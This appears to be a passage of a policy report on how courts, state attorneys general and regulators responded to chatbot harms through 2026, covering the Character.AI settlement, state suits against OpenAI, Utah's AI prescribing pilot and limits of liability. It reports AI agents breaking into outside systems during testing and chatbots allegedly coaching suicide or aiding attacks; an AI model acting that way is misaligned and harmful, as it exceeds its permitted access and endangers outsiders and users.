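Courts mostly compensate people for injuries and losses that have happened. If a company carelessly trains a dangerous model but it causes no injury or loss, usually nobody can sue.

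It is hard to prove what caused a harm when the person was already ill or in distress. People suing over chatbots have an advantage over those who sued social media companies, because a saved conversation can show exactly what the chatbot wrote. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. A saved copy of the schedule would be good evidence of the advice, but her parents would still have to show that she followed it and died as a result.

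Responsibility is harder to assign when another person acts between the chatbot and the victim, because the company can point to that person's choice to do wrong. A widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026), James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan how to kill him.

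Settlements weaken the last two steps. A settlement pays the victim but sets no precedent, and if its terms are secret, other companies learn little about what the law requires.

### From a death to a settlement

The suit against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, is one of the few that have led to a remedy for the harm. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of the chatbots, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. The last column of the table uses OpenAI's model numbers as a yardstick, although Character.AI ran its own models.

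| Date | Event | Months since the death | OpenAI's newest generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | The boy dies | 0 | GPT-4 |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | 8 | GPT-4 |
| May 2025 | A federal judge lets most of her claims proceed | 15 | GPT-4 |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stops open-ended chats for users under 18 | 21 | GPT-5 |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle with Garcia and other families | 22 | GPT-5 |
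| October 2026 | Courts dismiss the settled Character.AI cases | About 32 | GPT-6 |

Two model generations passed between the death and the formal end of the case. At the rate cited by the UN's scientific panel, the length of certain software tasks that AI agents can complete would have doubled four to eight times in that period.

The judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output is protected speech, but she did not decide whether Character.AI had caused the death. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, checked federal dockets and attorneys general's websites and found no other substantive ruling. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reported in June that courts had rejected chatbot defences based on Section 230, the law that shields websites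 from liability for what their users post. With so few rulings, these questions are not settled. Moen also lists a Chapter 11 bankruptcy case for Character.AI, which could leave people with newer claims waiting longer and collecting less.

Character.AI and OpenAI changed their products before any court ordered them to. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats two months before it agreed to settle the lawsuits against it, and OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after another teenager's parents sued it. The lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, as did pressure from government. The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them in October.

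### The states sue

Attorneys general can sue without waiting for a victim to do so. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, after an investigation that had widened to include possible criminal charges (Rohrer 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The case moved to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

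On 28 September Florida made a much bigger request, asking a court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in the state from ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion cites the Hugging Face and RubyGems incidents, attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. The motion also uses OpenAI's public support for slowing down against the company: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." The attorney general, James Uthmeier, argued that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026).

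If the court agreed, an old consumer law would impose limits that no federal statute imposes. But the judge would have to decide what counts as an independent guardrail, and whether misleading Floridians about a chatbot justifies controlling research in California. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that they filed separately in their own courts but shared lawyers and long identical passages. The complaints allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to kill themselves, and Idaho's also alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Some of the states also want limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show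 that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Texas filed a consumer protection suit nine days later, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

The states say that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tested its products adequately. This claim lets them cite the break-ins in a consumer protection case without finding a consumer whose computer was hacked. It also limits what they can expect to win, because a company can answer a deception claim by describing its product more honestly, without changing it.

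OpenAI says it has built protections for children that many rivals lack, and in August it released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The advocacy group Common Sense Media found that some of that version's protections did not work as intended.

The states are modeling their suits on their litigation against Meta, which ended in August 2026 with an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general joined that effort in 2023, far more than have sued OpenAI. The Meta litigation took almost three years, and at the same pace the October suits against OpenAI would end in the summer of 2029.

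### Acne cream and break-ins

Medicine offers a smoother example. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

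The stages suit the size of the risk. If the physician finds no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 3% (1 − 0.05^(1/100), at 95% confidence). After 500 patients without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. That rate is probably acceptable for acne cream, but it would be alarming for anti-seizure medicine. Utah also had some help from a 2024 law that created an AI office, which can relax existing rules for companies testing new products.

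Sector regulators can plan for a product with a stated purpose far more easily than for a general-purpose one. Nolla needed permission because it sells a medical service. ChatGPT also gives medical advice, among many other uses, and the parents in the epilepsy case allege that it was effectively practising medicine without a licence.

The summer's break-ins fit existing law even less well. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, targets people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Prosecutors would have trouble using it against a developer whose agent broke in while trying to pass a test, unless someone at the company intended the break-in. The federal government had imposed no sanction for the break-ins by the end of September and had publicly announced none by early December. It had been much more willing to use an old law in June, when it applied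 export controls to Anthropic's models.

Narayanan and Kapoor had imagined something close to these incidents. They described a robot that, when told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible, might break traffic laws or try to steal. They expected such behaviour to lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign" long before anyone trusted the system with important decisions. As they would have predicted, the problem in the Hugging Face attack surfaced in testing, and OpenAI shut down the unreleased model involved. But the test harmed an outsider, and OpenAI soon released a more capable model.

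### When the damages exceed the company

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety measure costs $2 billion and would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $10 billion to society. A developer with $1 trillion in assets can lose no more than that, so the measure saves it only $1 billion in expected damages, or $500 million if victims have an even chance of proving that it caused the harm. Fear of lawsuits alone would not persuade it to spend the $2 billion. Liability also adds no deterrent against human extinction, because nobody would survive to sue.

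As a partial fix, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a developer causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts add punitive damages for the risk it took. Developers would then be penalized for near-misses, while they could still afford to pay. But courts would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such estimates have no sound basis.

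### Verdicts on two sizes of harm

One checkable version of the optimists' claim about harms to individuals is that, by December 2026, people harmed by chatbots would have received compensation under laws not written for AI, and those laws would have led developers to change their products. This was partly borne out. Several families obtained settlements, and Character.AI and OpenAI added protections for minors. However, dozens of private suits against OpenAI were still pending, and new rules may explain some of the product changes. The verdict would be "borne out" if one settlement and one safer product were enough, but "not borne out" if the claim required a court to find a company liable.

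By the same date, existing law had not placed an enforceable limit on any developer to stop its AI from acting outside human control, so the claim was not borne out for catastrophic harms. If any restraint on a dangerous model counts, whatever the reason for it, the claim was partly borne out because of the June export order. An injunction in Florida would be the first real counterexample, though it would rest on a state consumer law that was not written to address runaway AI.
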